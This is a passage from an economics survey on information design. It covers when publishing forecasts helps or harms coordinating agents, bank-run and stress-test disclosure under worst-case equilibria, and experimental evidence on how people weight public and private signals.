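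The forecast raises the trio's total payoff by 2.06. But if seven people were in Ann's position, their combined loss would exceed what Bob and Carol gain. In general, a forecast can lower the total payoff only if someone is highly central and many others try to match them. The total can't fall if everyone puts the same total weight on matching others, or if every tie is equally strong in both directions.

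More ties can therefore make a forecast either more or less valuable. The next table uses the same signals and a group of nine people.

| Ties | Total gain from the forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Bob and Carol match each other, and seven others follow Bob with weight 0.2 | −0.41 |
| Everyone spreads a weight of 0.95 evenly over the other eight | 11.14 |

The paper likens the harmful pattern to over-the-counter financial markets, where a dense core of dealers trade with each other and many smaller firms depend on them. Production networks also have hubs, but fewer ties between them.

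Publishing the forecast does harm only when the forecast is poor. In the group of nine, the forecast is 5.3 percent as precise as a private signal, and raising that to 6.2 percent makes the total gain positive. With other tie strengths and more people at the edge, a core of this kind can cause harm only if the forecast is less than 24 percent as precise as a private signal. An agency with a reasonably good forecast can therefore publish it without mapping the network first.

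People at the edge may also keep useful news to themselves. If Ann alone had the forecast, she would gain 0.05 by keeping it private and lose 0.41 by sharing it, so she would stay quiet even though sharing would raise the trio's total payoff by 2.06.

Publishing is more likely to hurt a sender who cares only about how close actions are to the state, because this sender doesn't count Bob and Carol's gain from matching each other. With a flat prior, publishing hurts this sender when the average of (centrality − 1)² is above 1. This can happen if two leaders follow each other, but not if everyone else follows a single leader who follows nobody. In a star, Murayama finds that this sender should inform either everyone or everyone except the centre. Leaving out the centre removes every tie between informed people, so they have no reason to overuse the forecast.

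### Why the two games give opposite advice

Write g for the weight Ann puts on matching Bob. Expanding the squares in her payoff gives

2 × (her action × [(1 − g) × state + g × Bob's action] − half her action squared) − g × Bob's action squared − (1 − g) × state squared

The first part is twice the payoff in an investment game, and no disclosure rule can change the last term. The difference from the investment game is the term −g × Bob's action squared. Large swings in Bob's action lower Ann's payoff whatever she does, whereas an investing firm's payoff depends on its partners' actions only through the return on its own investment.

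If we measure all actions from the state, Bob's larger error lowers Ann's payoff by 0.85, while the forecast raises the rest of her payoff by 0.43. This remaining part always rises by the forecast's Bayesian weight times the square of the person's centrality, so without the extra term even a noisy forecast would help everyone in every network. Even with the term, only a noisy forecast can do harm, because a perfect one would lead all three to match the state.

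An agency should therefore ask whether a large firm's swings harm its partners in any way other than by changing the return on their own investment. A supplier that must pay for idle warehouses whenever its main customer cuts orders is more like Ann than like a firm in the investment game.

### Senders who want agreement

Some senders mainly want receivers to act alike. *Maximizing Social Welfare and Agreement via Information Design in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games* (Sezer, Khazaei and Eksin, 2023) measures disagreement by the squared gaps between each action and the average, and proves that revealing nothing always minimizes it. If firms are identical and share a state, a public announcement does equally well, since they all react the same way. In the star, it does worse because the assembler invests 4θ and the suppliers 3θ.

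Separating groups doesn't necessarily increase disagreement. In *Platform-Induced Coordination*, actions can vary more when users see only posts by the opposite type than when they see only posts by their own, because segregated feeds make each group more uniform.

Sezer and colleagues also consider a sender who puts weight λ on agreement and 1 − λ on welfare. For identical substitutes of strength h, they find that full disclosure is at least as good as silence if λ is below (1 − h)/(2 − h). But their welfare formula counts each interaction between two players once, although it enters both players' payoffs. Counting it twice makes welfare equal to the total variance of actions, on their payoff scale. Disagreement can't exceed total variance, so every disclosure rule is at least as good as silence if λ is below one half, whatever the network. The same error undermines their claim that full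 disclosure maximizes welfare whenever the state is common and ties are symmetric. The two rivals with β = −0.5 are a counterexample to that claim.

One half is a cautious threshold for λ. In the star network with β = 0.5, full disclosure creates a total variance of 34 and disagreement of only 0.67, so it is better than disclosing nothing unless λ is above 0.98.

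## Check whether the same news could lead to more than one outcome

Firms that can adjust their investment by small amounts have only one equilibrium when r is below 1, but yes-or-no choices often allow more than one. For example, a bank's depositors either stay or withdraw, and if enough of them withdraw, the bank fails and those who stayed lose money. The same news about the bank can lead to calm or to a run, depending on what depositors expect each other to do.

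### Calm and panic on the same facts

*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies a bank of this kind. The bank survives if the share of depositors who withdraw is below its strength, θ. A bank with θ at or below 0 fails whatever depositors do, and one with θ above 1 always survives. Compared with withdrawing, a depositor who stays gains 0.4 if the bank survives and loses 0.6 if it fails, so she stays if she thinks the chance of survival is above 0.6. Economists call this a regime-change game, because a currency peg or a government can also fall when enough people turn against it.

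Suppose everyone knows that θ = 0.5. If all depositors stay, the bank survives and they were right to stay. If they all withdraw, it fails and they were right to withdraw. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the same is true for any known θ above 0 and up to 1.

A global game gives each depositor slightly different private information, which can leave only one equilibrium. Suppose each depositor sees θ plus her own error, drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, and the prior is flat over a wide range. A depositor with a signal above 1.1 knows the bank is safe and stays. A depositor with a slightly lower signal expects many others to have signals above 1.1, so she stays too, and the same reasoning spreads to lower signals. Similar reasoning spreads upwards from depositors whose signals are so low that they know the bank will fail and withdraw. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, with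 depositors staying if their signals are above it and withdrawing if they are below.

To find the cutoff, let θ* be the strength of the strongest bank that a run brings down. At that strength, a share θ* of depositors have signals below the cutoff and withdraw. With a flat prior, a depositor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff also puts probability θ* on the bank being stronger than θ*, and so surviving. She is indifferent when this probability is 0.6, so θ* is 0.6. Runs bring down every bank with a strength of 0.6 or less, and the cutoff signal is 0.62.

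Suppose a regulator truthfully announces that θ is above 0. This restores the second equilibrium that private noise had removed, in which everyone stays. Any bank with θ above 0 survives if nobody withdraws. But the run on banks up to 0.6 also remains an equilibrium. A depositor with a signal of 0.62 already knew that θ was at least 0.52, so she learns nothing from the announcement.

If the regulator can count on depositors to choose the favourable equilibrium, announcing whether θ is above 0 is an optimal policy, because it saves every bank that can survive. If the regulator plans for the worst equilibrium, it must assume that the same announcement will save no bank that would otherwise have failed.

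### Two investors, two assumptions

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, compare these assumptions in a two-investor example, an asymmetric version of the one Mathevet, Perego and Taneva solved in *On Information Design in Games*.

Investing costs Dana 7 and Evan 8. Each gets 3 back if the other also invests, and another 9 if the state is good. Good and bad states are equally likely, and the sender wants to maximise the expected number of people who invest. If q is the probability of the good state, their gains from investing are:

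| | If the other doesn't invest | If the other invests |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9q − 7 | 9q − 4 |
| Evan | 9q − 8 | 9q − 5 |

If the sender stays silent, q is 0.5. Evan would lose 0.5 even if Dana invested, so he doesn't invest. Dana would then lose 2.5 by investing alone, so she doesn't either. Under full disclosure, both invest in the good state, where each gains even by investing alone, and neither invests in the bad state, so the expected number of investors is 1. These results don't depend on which equilibrium the sender expects.

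The sender can do better by sending a public "good" signal in every good state and some bad ones, as the prosecutor did. If q is at least 5/9, it is an equilibrium for both to invest. A trusting sender can therefore send the signal in four fifths of bad states, which makes the expected number of investors 1.8. But at q = 5/9, investing alone would lose Dana 2 and Evan 3 on average, so it is also an equilibrium for neither to invest. A cautious sender needs q to be above 7/9, so that Dana invests whatever Evan does and Evan then invests too. This sender can send the signal in just under two sevenths of bad states, which makes the expected number of investors almost 1.29.

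With private messages, a trusting sender can always recommend investing to Dana, and recommend it to Evan whenever the state is good and four fifths of the time when it is bad. Dana learns nothing about the state, but she expects Evan to invest 90 percent of the time, so her expected gain from investing is 0.2. The expected number of investors is 1.9. But there is again an equilibrium in which neither of them invests, so a cautious sender has to use different private messages, which bring the expected number close to 1.5.

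| Disclosure rule | Expected number investing, favourable equilibrium | Expected number investing, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1 |
| Best public signal for each assumption | 1.8 | 1.29 |
| Best private messages for each assumption | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The trusting sender's private recommendations are risky, because nobody invests if Dana and Evan settle on the worst equilibrium. The sender should prefer them to the guaranteed 1.5 only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the two will settle on the favourable equilibrium.

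### Private messages that rule out refusal

*Persuasion of interacting receivers* (Zeng, 2026) gives a solution that guarantees 1.5 with private messages. Each investor can get a strong or a weak reason to invest. The table shows how often the sender uses each pair of messages.

| Dana's message | Evan's message | Out of 36 good cases | Out of 36 bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 28 | 8 |
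| Weak | Strong | 8 | 1 |
| Weak | Weak | 0 | 9 |
| Don't invest | Don't invest | 0 | 18 |

Start by assuming that neither will invest, and see who would change their mind:

1. A strong message tells Dana that the state is good with probability 7/9, so she breaks even alone. It tells Evan that the probability is 8/9, and he also breaks even alone.
2. When Evan gets a weak message, Dana has a strong one in 36 of the 45 possible cases and will invest. Evan gains 4 in 28 of these and loses 5 in 8. In the other 9 cases Dana has a weak message, and if she doesn't invest he loses 8. His total is 112 − 40 − 72 = 0.
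3. When Dana gets a weak message, she now knows that Evan will invest whether his message is strong or weak. She gains 5 in 8 cases and loses 4 in 10, for a total of 0.

The sender can make every step strictly profitable by moving a tiny share of the bad cases from the first two rows to the last. Then no one with a strong or weak message refuses in equilibrium. Both invest in every good state and in almost half of the bad ones.

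If the sender replaced "strong" and "weak" with a plain recommendation to invest, both investors would put probability 2/3 on the good state. Dana would lose 1 by investing alone and Evan would lose 2, so both might refuse again. A cautious sender therefore needs more than recommendations that meet the obedience condition. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that designers in games of incomplete information can always limit themselves to such recommendations only if they assume their preferred equilibrium will occur.

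### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues give a test that shows what a cautious sender can achieve without first working out the messages. In the test, the sender approaches the investors one at a time, in a random order, and asks them to invest. Each investor knows how the sender picks the order but not their own place in it, and assumes that only those approached earlier will invest. An outcome satisfies sequential obedience if some random order makes everyone strictly willing to invest. This sequence is only a way to do the calculation, since the real investors act at the same time.

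At q = 2/3, Dana loses 1 if she invests alone and gains 2 if Evan has already agreed. Evan loses 2 alone and gains 1 if Dana has already agreed. If Dana always went first, she would refuse. But suppose she goes first two thirds of the time:

- Dana's average gain is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0.
- Evan's average gain is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0.

Both gains are positive for any q above 2/3. Below 2/3, no order works, because whoever goes first, the two gains add up to 18q − 12, which is negative. At q = 2/3, the sender can include half of the bad states, which gives the limit of 1.5.

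An imaginary queue gives the right answer because any messages that rule out refusal imply a suitable order, and a suitable order can be turned into such messages. To derive the order from the messages, suppose that nobody invests at first and that each person switches to investing when it becomes strictly profitable. The order in which they switch is of the kind that sequential obedience requires. To turn a suitable order into private messages, Morris and colleagues give each investor a number, equal to a random starting number plus the investor's place in the queue. They set the probabilities so that an investor with the number 1 is almost certain that the state is good and invests regardless of what others do. An investor with a 2 can then count on anyone with a 1 to invest, an investor with a 3 can count on anyone with a 2, and so on. This construction requires a state in which everyone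 would invest even alone, and the outcome must have everyone investing in that state at least some of the time.

The test becomes simple when receivers are alike. In the model of *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, a person who joins gains b − c, where b is the basic return and c the cost, plus λ times the share of the others who join. The sender can pool good and bad states as long as an average gain stays positive, and what it may count in that average depends on its assumption:

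| What the sender relies on | Average gain that must be positive |
|---|---|
| Favourable equilibrium | b − c + λ |
| Worst equilibrium, private messages | b − c + λ/2 |
| Worst equilibrium, public messages | b − c |

A cautious sender with private messages can therefore count on half the benefit of coordination, as if each person expected half of the others to join. The paper ranks states by how much each weakens the incentive to join relative to the welfare it adds, and includes them in that order until the average incentive reaches zero. In its vaccination and technology examples, designs that assume the favourable equilibrium guarantee less welfare than that equilibrium would produce.

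Under the best rule, everyone joins or nobody does. Morris and colleagues prove that this holds even when people have different costs, if the differences aren't too large and the sender values each extra participant at least as much as the one before.

The gap between the two assumptions can disappear if the sender can keep releasing information while people act. *Informational Puts* (2024) finds that such a sender can take any outcome that is possible in a favourable equilibrium and make it the only equilibrium outcome.

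### Stress tests

Bank regulators usually publish their findings instead of sending private messages, and depositors have their own information. Goldstein and Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, study a policymaker who commits to abandon a regime if its strength is below a threshold. People who see that the policymaker has not abandoned it become more optimistic, so fewer attack, and a stress test with a pass mark works the same way.

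In the bank example, depositors' signals have errors of up to 0.1, and without a test, runs bring down banks with strengths up to 0.6. The best pass mark is just above 0.52. If depositors fear a run that would bring down passing banks up to 0.6, the depositor at the cutoff has a signal of 0.62 and thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.52 and 0.72. She therefore gives the bank a 60 percent chance of survival, which makes her indifferent between withdrawing and staying. A pass mark slightly above 0.52 removes the bottom of her range, so she stays. Depositors with slightly lower signals can then count on more people staying, so they stay too, and the same reasoning continues until nobody withdraws from a bank that has passed. If the pass mark is below 0.52, her range doesn't change and the run can still happen.

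The test saves banks with strengths between 0.52 and 0.6 by grouping them with much stronger banks. If the regulator published exact strengths instead, every bank up to 1 could face a run. But under the test, banks between 0 and 0.52 fail, though they would have survived if everyone had stayed calm.

The test is less useful when depositors have accurate private information about their bank, because they are harder to reassure. If the largest error in that information is σ, and σ isn't too large, the best pass mark in this example is 0.6 − 0.8σ. With errors of up to 0.5, the regulator can lower the pass mark to 0.2.

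Inostroza and Pavan prove that a cautious regulator loses nothing by getting all depositors to take the same action. Starting from any disclosure policy, the regulator can work out which banks would fail under the worst response to it, and then also announce whether the bank in question would survive. If a depositor hears that her bank would survive, she can rule out exactly the cases in which staying would lose her money. Staying then looks at least as good to her as before at every step of her reasoning, so everyone stays. The same banks survive as under the original policy, and no depositor stays in a bank that fails or leaves one that survives.

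Depositors must still disagree about how strong the bank is. Some stay because they think it would survive any run, and others stay because they expect the first group to stay. If the regulator convinced everyone that θ was 0.55, nobody would have a reason to stay regardless of what the others did, and a run would again be possible.

### When a pass or fail grade isn't enough

The regulator needs to announce only "pass" or "fail" if no announcement can change which depositors are more optimistic. The bank example meets this condition, as do models with normally distributed errors. Inostroza and Pavan construct a case that doesn't. The bank's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and depositors stay if they think the bank has more than, say, a 52 percent chance of surviving. Each depositor has a high or a low private signal. If the regulator passes every bank with strength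 above 0, all depositors think there is a 50 percent chance that strength exceeds 1, so they might all withdraw.

The regulator can save all of these banks by also announcing whether the strength θ is intermediate (between 5/6 and 7/6) or extreme (outside that range). If θ is extreme, a high signal is better news than a low one. Depositors with high signals put probability 8/15 on θ being above 1, so they stay whatever the others do. There are enough of them to save any bank with θ above 1/3, so depositors with low signals put probability at least 11/15 on the bank surviving, and they stay too. If θ is intermediate, a low signal is better news, so the same reasoning starts with the depositors who have low signals and then extends to the rest.

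The best test may pass some banks that are weaker than ones it fails. In the example with errors of up to 0.1, the regulator can pass banks with θ between 0.46 and 0.50 and those just above 0.52, but still fail those between 0.50 and 0.52. The depositor with a signal of 0.62 isn't affected, because she already knows that θ is at least 0.52. Depositors with lower signals become less confident, but they all still put the chance of survival above 0.6.

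A single pass mark is best if, in addition, the critical depositors cannot rule out that the bank is hopeless and the regulator values saving a bank sufficiently more when it is stronger. Inostroza and Pavan note that Goldstein and Huang's setting does not meet these conditions, so a test that fails some banks while passing weaker ones would save more banks there. A regulator would probably struggle to defend such a test to the owners of a bank that failed it.

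A policymaker who acts without a prior commitment can make things worse. In Lukyanov (2025), *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, a policymaker can intervene at the start to make an attack less attractive, but doing so also signals something about the regime. If people's private information is fairly imprecise, this signalling helps the policymaker when fundamentals are strong and hurts when they are weak.

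### Confusing a few people slightly

Private messages can protect weak banks that no public announcement could. Li, Song and Zhao find in *Global manipulation by local obfuscation* that the best policy tells some people the true strength of the regime (here, the bank) and slightly overstates it to others.

For example, suppose depositors have no information of their own, and the bank's strength θ is equally likely to be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. If everyone withdrew, the bank would survive only at 1.1. The regulator tells 65 percent of depositors the true strength and tells the rest a number that is 0.1 higher. Everyone knows the rule but not which group they are in.

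1. A depositor who hears 1.1 thinks this is true with probability 0.65. That is above 0.6, so she stays whatever the others do. Anyone who hears 1.2 knows the bank is safe.
2. A depositor who hears 1.0 also thinks it is true with probability 0.65. If it is, 35 percent of depositors heard 1.1 and will stay. At most 65 percent can withdraw, so the bank survives, and she stays too.
3. The same argument applies to depositors who hear 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.7. Even the weakest bank can survive if 65 percent withdraw.

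Under the private scheme, nobody withdraws from any of the five banks. With public messages, a cautious regulator that wanted depositors to stay would have to keep the probability that their bank was the strongest above 0.6, so it could protect the other four in only about a sixth of cases. But the private scheme works only if depositors don't compare numbers. If two depositors who heard 0.8 and 0.9 compared them, both would know that the true strength was 0.8.

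### Pooling weak cases with strong ones is not the same as damping a reaction

The investment agency could damp firms' reactions by withholding its forecast, but it could not change average investment. When people make yes-or-no choices, disclosure can change the average. In Dana and Evan's game, the expected number of investors ranges from 0 under silence to nearly 1.5 under the best cautious rule. The sender raises the number by sending the same messages in some bad states as in good ones, so that people take part who would refuse if they knew the truth.

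Complete silence works only if people are already confident enough. If the good state had a prior probability of 0.8, Dana would invest without any news and Evan would follow, so silence would guarantee two investors. Full disclosure would reduce the expected number to 1.6. At a prior of 0.5, silence is the worst policy in the table.

Higher participation can also hurt the participants. Under full disclosure, Dana and Evan together gain 4.5 on average. Under the private messages that guarantee an average of 1.5 investors, they gain about 2.25, because they also invest in nearly half of the bad states. A regulator that prevents a run usually helps depositors, but a sender who raises money for a project may not help its investors.

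### When nobody will go first

All of these chains start with someone who would act even if no one else did. If there is no such person in any state, it remains possible under every disclosure policy that everyone refuses to act.

*Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning* (Li and Chen, 2026) studies lorries that can save fuel by driving close together. An operator knows how much of the road ahead is suitable for this and decides what to tell the drivers. Joining takes time and fuel, and a driver who finds no partner saves nothing. A driver who expects the others to refuse should therefore refuse too, however good the road is.

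| What lorries know privately | Silence | Full disclosure | Best two-message rule | Worst equilibrium, any public rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own joining costs | 0% | 5.15% | 8.74% | 0% |
| Noisy observations of the road | 0% | 39.27% | 51.83% | 0% |

The first three columns of percentages show participation in a favourable equilibrium. When lorries have noisy observations, the rule that maximises participation lowers the average gain per lorry from $0.087 under full disclosure to $0.076.

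Private messages don't help either. Suppose the good state were worth 6 to Dana and Evan instead of 9. In that state, Dana would gain 2 and Evan 1 if both invested, but Dana would lose 1 and Evan 2 if they invested alone. Whatever the sender told them, each would refuse to invest if they expected the other to refuse. The sender could solve this by revealing the state and promising to pay Dana slightly more than 1 if she invests in the good state and Evan doesn't. Dana would then invest in the good state, so Evan would too, and the sender would never have to pay.

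The sender can sometimes reduce the risk of going first by withholding the names of those who have joined. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses public letters whose organisers publish the signatures only if enough people sign, for example 200 members of a university's staff. If too few sign, the names are never published. In the paper's example, this lowers the state above which people join from 0.643 to 0.618. The method still requires a group committed to signing whatever others do, and in favourable conditions that group must be large enough to trigger publication on its own.

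## Compare the predicted reaction with how people behave

All the predictions so far assume that receivers find the equilibrium, even though each must work out what the others will do while the others do the same. In laboratory experiments, people give public signals extra weight, but usually less than they would in equilibrium. The main exception is poor public signals, which people trust far more than they should.

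### Two signals and a partner

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, ran a two-player beauty contest with 288 participants, mostly students, in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer drew a state between 50 and 450 for each pair. Each player saw one private signal and one shared with their partner, both within 10 of the state, and then chose a number. At r = 0.5, a player earned 200 points minus the squared distances of their number from the state and from their partner's number. Other values of r weighted the two distances differently. The game left out Morris and Shin's zero-sum race, which would have complicated the task without changing anyone's best response.

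To measure the weights, Cornand and Heinemann regressed the player's number minus the public signal on the private signal minus the public signal. The slope is the weight on the private signal, and one minus the slope is the weight on the public signal. Later sessions added r = 0.75. The table uses averages from the second half of the rounds, reported in Cornand and Heinemann (2015), *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*.

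| r | Observed weight on the public signal | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

When players had no reason to coordinate, they weighted the two equally precise signals correctly. As r rose, they relied more on the public signal, but still less than they would in equilibrium. At r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, they got no closer to equilibrium with practice.

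At r = 1, only matching the partner matters, so players should ignore their private signals, but players still gave those signals about a quarter of the weight. The public signal was still very useful. In this game, groups earned an average of 10 out of a possible 100 points per round with only private signals. The same groups earned 88 when they also had a public signal, though by then they had more experience.

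### Reasoning that stops early

One explanation is that people think through only a few rounds of the problem. Suppose, for example, that r is 0.75, the public signal is 100 and the private signal is 110.

1. A level-1 player ignores coordination and chooses the best estimate of the state, 105. The weight on the public signal is 0.5.
2. A level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1. The partner's private signal is 105 on average, so the partner should choose 102.5, halfway between 100 and 105. The best response is 0.25 × 105 + 0.75 × 102.5 = 103.1, which puts a weight of 0.69 on the public signal.
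3. A level-3 player assumes that the partner is at level 2 and will choose about 101.6. The best response is 102.4, and the weight is 0.76.

In equilibrium the player would choose 102, with a weight of 0.80. Two rounds of best responses therefore move the weight most of the way from 0.5 to 0.8, but the observed average of 0.66 is slightly below the weight after one round. At r = 0.5, level 2 predicts a weight of 0.63, and players averaged 0.56.

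Level 2 describes average behavior better than individual behavior. At r = 0.75, 22 percent of players weighted the signals about equally, 8 percent were close to level 2, 3 percent were close to equilibrium, and 12.5 percent ignored their private signal.

When asked to guess their partner's estimate of the state, players also underestimated how much the public signal revealed about that estimate. In the published version, Cornand and Heinemann (2013) attribute the low weights to this mistake, but in the 2010 version it could explain only part of the shortfall.

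### When a forecast can still do harm

Firms in the beauty contest benefit from a forecast, however noisy, as long as they give it less than twice the weight its accuracy justifies. Their loss is quadratic in the weight and lowest at the justified weight, so giving the forecast twice that weight leaves them no better off than ignoring it.

Let d = r × p_x/(p_x + p_y), which is always below 1. A level-2 firm weights the forecast at 1 + d times the justified amount, a level-3 firm at 1 + d + d² times, and a firm in equilibrium at 1/(1 − d) times. Because 1 + d is always below 2, publishing the forecast to level-2 firms is always better than withholding it. The next table uses r = 0.75, p_x = 1 and p_y = 0.125, the forecast that did the most harm in the earlier beauty contest example.

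| How firms reason | Weight on the forecast | Loss (1 under silence) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Level 2 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Level 3 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Cornand and Heinemann prove a stronger result for the beauty contest, that every improvement in the forecast raises welfare if receivers are at level 1, level 2 or any mixture of the two. At level 3, a more precise forecast can lower welfare, but silence can be better only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the forecast. They conclude that if people behave as they do in the experiments, a forecast more precise than private information can't reduce welfare.

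Their exception is a policymaker who can act as a perfect substitute for the receivers. Suppose a government can also invest, and its investment plus a firm's should match demand. If the government and each firm have equally precise signals, the government should keep its signal secret and invest half of what it indicates, while each firm invests half of what its own signal indicates. The total then equals the best estimate of demand from both signals. If the government publishes its signal, firms that reason beyond level 1 shift weight from their own signals to the government's, and the total depends too much on the government's signal. Publishing makes no difference with level-1 firms.

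The general conclusion also depends on who is in the audience. Cornand and Heinemann simulated welfare with the mixture of players they had observed, and better forecasts always helped, mainly because many players' weights lay outside the range between level 1 and equilibrium. Without those players, a better forecast could do harm in some cases where r was above 0.75 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the forecast. If everyone is at least at level 1, a better forecast can do harm even when only a small share of players play the equilibrium.

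Limited reasoning also weakens the case for informing only some receivers. For the forecast in the table, the best share to inform rises from 50 percent in equilibrium to 87 percent at level 2.

### People trust poor forecasts too much

In the Strasbourg experiment, the public and private signals were always equally precise. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015) varied the precision of the public signal in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*. Their 108 participants played in groups of six, with r = 0.85 in twelve groups and r = 0.5 in the other six. The private signal was always within 10 of the state, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20. In each round, participants first gave their best estimate of the state and then chose an action. The table shows the average weight they put on the public signal, with the theoretical weight in brackets.

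| Largest public error | Estimate of the state | Action, r = 0.5 | Action, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 20 | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.17) | 0.61 (0.41) |

Participants gave too little weight to a good public signal and far too much to a poor one, even when they were only estimating the state. Coordination raised the weight further. The increase roughly matches one to four levels of reasoning, if level 1 is the participants' own estimate instead of the correct one.

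This partly restores the case for withholding poor forecasts. If everyone used the average weight of 0.48 in every round, the mean squared gap between action and state would be 19 percent larger than without the public signal. With the weight of 0.61, it would be 64 percent larger. The harm at r = 0.5 is surprising because, in equilibrium with normal errors, a forecast can do harm only if r is above 0.5.

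The wording of the instructions may have contributed. They described the public signal as "twice as informative" as the private one when its largest error was 5, and as "two times less precise" when it was 20. A participant who took this literally might put a weight of 2/3 on the public signal in the first case and 1/3 in the second, close to the observed 0.72 and 0.36. The correct weight on the less precise signal is much lower because, in half of all rounds, it adds nothing to the private signal. Firms reading a forecast with a published margin of error could easily make a similar mistake.

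Donald Dale and John Morgan (2012) also varied precision in an earlier beauty contest experiment. According to Baeriswyl and Cornand, they found that people put an inefficiently high weight on a public signal of low accuracy. Dale and Morgan attributed this to a dislike of choosing near the ends of a scale, which would keep people from giving any signal a weight close to zero. They didn't ask participants to estimate the state, so they couldn't separate misreading the signal from wanting to coordinate. Baeriswyl and Cornand's participants often chose the ends of the scale, so Dale and Morgan's explanation doesn't fit their results.

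### Are private messages as persuasive as theory says?

*Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) tested a sender who wants people to invest. Two players each decide whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. A player who doesn't invest gets 170 points.

| Payoff from investing | Good project, both invest | Good project, one invests | Bad project, both invest | Bad project, one invests |
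|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 210 | 180 | 100 | 70 |
| Miscoordination game | 210 | 260 | 20 | 70 |

In the first experiment, with 432 participants, a computer recommended investing in every good project and some bad ones. Public messages gave both players the same recommendation. With private messages, the computer recommended each bad project to at most one player, and neither player saw the other's message.

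The theory predicted that public messages would raise investment by 3 percentage points in the coordination game and lower it by 4 in the miscoordination game. They actually raised it by 9 points in the coordination game and made no significant difference in the other. Players followed private recommendations less often than public ones, and expected others to do the same. Ziegler gives two reasons. The first is that private messages make the game harder to think through, so behaviour is more erratic. The second is that players invested less after following a private message into a bad project that the computer had told their partner to avoid. They did not react this way when a public message had misled them both.

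The coordination game also has an equilibrium in which nobody invests, whatever the messages. The cautious sender described in the previous section would have to plan for it. When following the recommendations was also an equilibrium, players invested 44 percent of the time, compared with the 64 percent predicted in the favourable equilibrium and 0 percent in the worst one. Planning for the worst would have been too pessimistic here, though players whose partner refused to invest lost only points.

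In a second experiment with 360 participants, people took the sender's role. They chose public messages in 55 percent of rounds, and more often in the coordination game. If anything, they recommended bad projects more often than was good for their own earnings, because they underestimated how many players would stop following their recommendations.

Ziegler's senders wanted more investment, whereas the agency wants to avoid swings, so these results don't show whether the agency should publish its forecast. They do suggest that it will gain less from private messages than the formulas predict, especially if firms can later see that others got better information.

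### What field studies can identify

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only how people respond to the announcements officials chose to make, and they can't see what each person knew privately. Cornand and Heinemann cite several studies that each measure part of the problem.

Christina and David Romer compared Federal Reserve and private forecasts, and Svensson also relied on their comparison. Such a comparison can help an agency judge p_y against p_x, but it doesn't show how much weight people give to either forecast.

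Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher (2007) studied how markets responded to statements by members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They argue that imprecise public information makes the committee's later decisions harder to predict. We would expect this if traders relied too much on poor signals. But officials may also speak less precisely when the outlook is unusually uncertain, and decisions would then be harder to predict even if traders used the statements sensibly.

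Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2009) come closer to measuring the effect of publicity itself. They studied lenders that shared a borrower and found that making information public increased defaults, permanently reduced the borrower's debt and left it with fewer lenders. A lender has more to fear from bad news when other lenders have also seen it. But we can't tell from these outcomes whether public news led lenders to give less weight to their own assessments.

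Common information can do harm in quite different settings. Ziegler cites Sacha Kapoor and Arvind Magesan (2014), who found that traffic-light countdowns visible to everyone increased accidents.

Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition*, start by observing that central-bank announcements affect the economy less than models predict. Either limited reasoning or inattention could explain this. In their model, complementarity makes people pay more attention to an announcement and then give it more weight, so a weak response in the field could come from less attention than predicted or from less weight.

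To detect crowding out, a researcher has to compare how much private research people do with and without official announcements. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) makes this comparison in a laboratory, where subjects decide how much information to buy. When their prior favoured one answer over the other, subjects bought more if they were promised that free information would follow. An agency therefore can't assume that firms will do less research when they expect a forecast.

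### Showing people what others do

An agency can also publish what firms are doing instead of what it knows about demand. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who decides whose behaviour people see. This isn't Bayesian persuasion, because there is no unknown state and people treat whoever they see as typical, without allowing for how the designer chose what to show them.

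The main example is a guessing game in which the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. People who don't reason at all guess 50 on average, and each further level of reasoning lowers the guess. With full transparency, people see a representative sample of the players less sophisticated than themselves. With less transparency, they mostly see those who reason almost as deeply as they do, so they overestimate how sophisticated the others are and guess lower.

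| | Average guess | Level-3 guess | Level-6 guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 29.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Low transparency | 27.3 | 17.8 | 10.1 |

Transparency brings the guesses closer together but raises their average, so a designer who wants people to agree on a low number faces a trade-off. In a linear version of the game, Ebrahimi and colleagues find that full transparency, the lowest feasible level or something in between can be best, depending on the parameters. For the standard game with a target of two thirds, they calculate that full transparency is best unless people reason very deeply on average.

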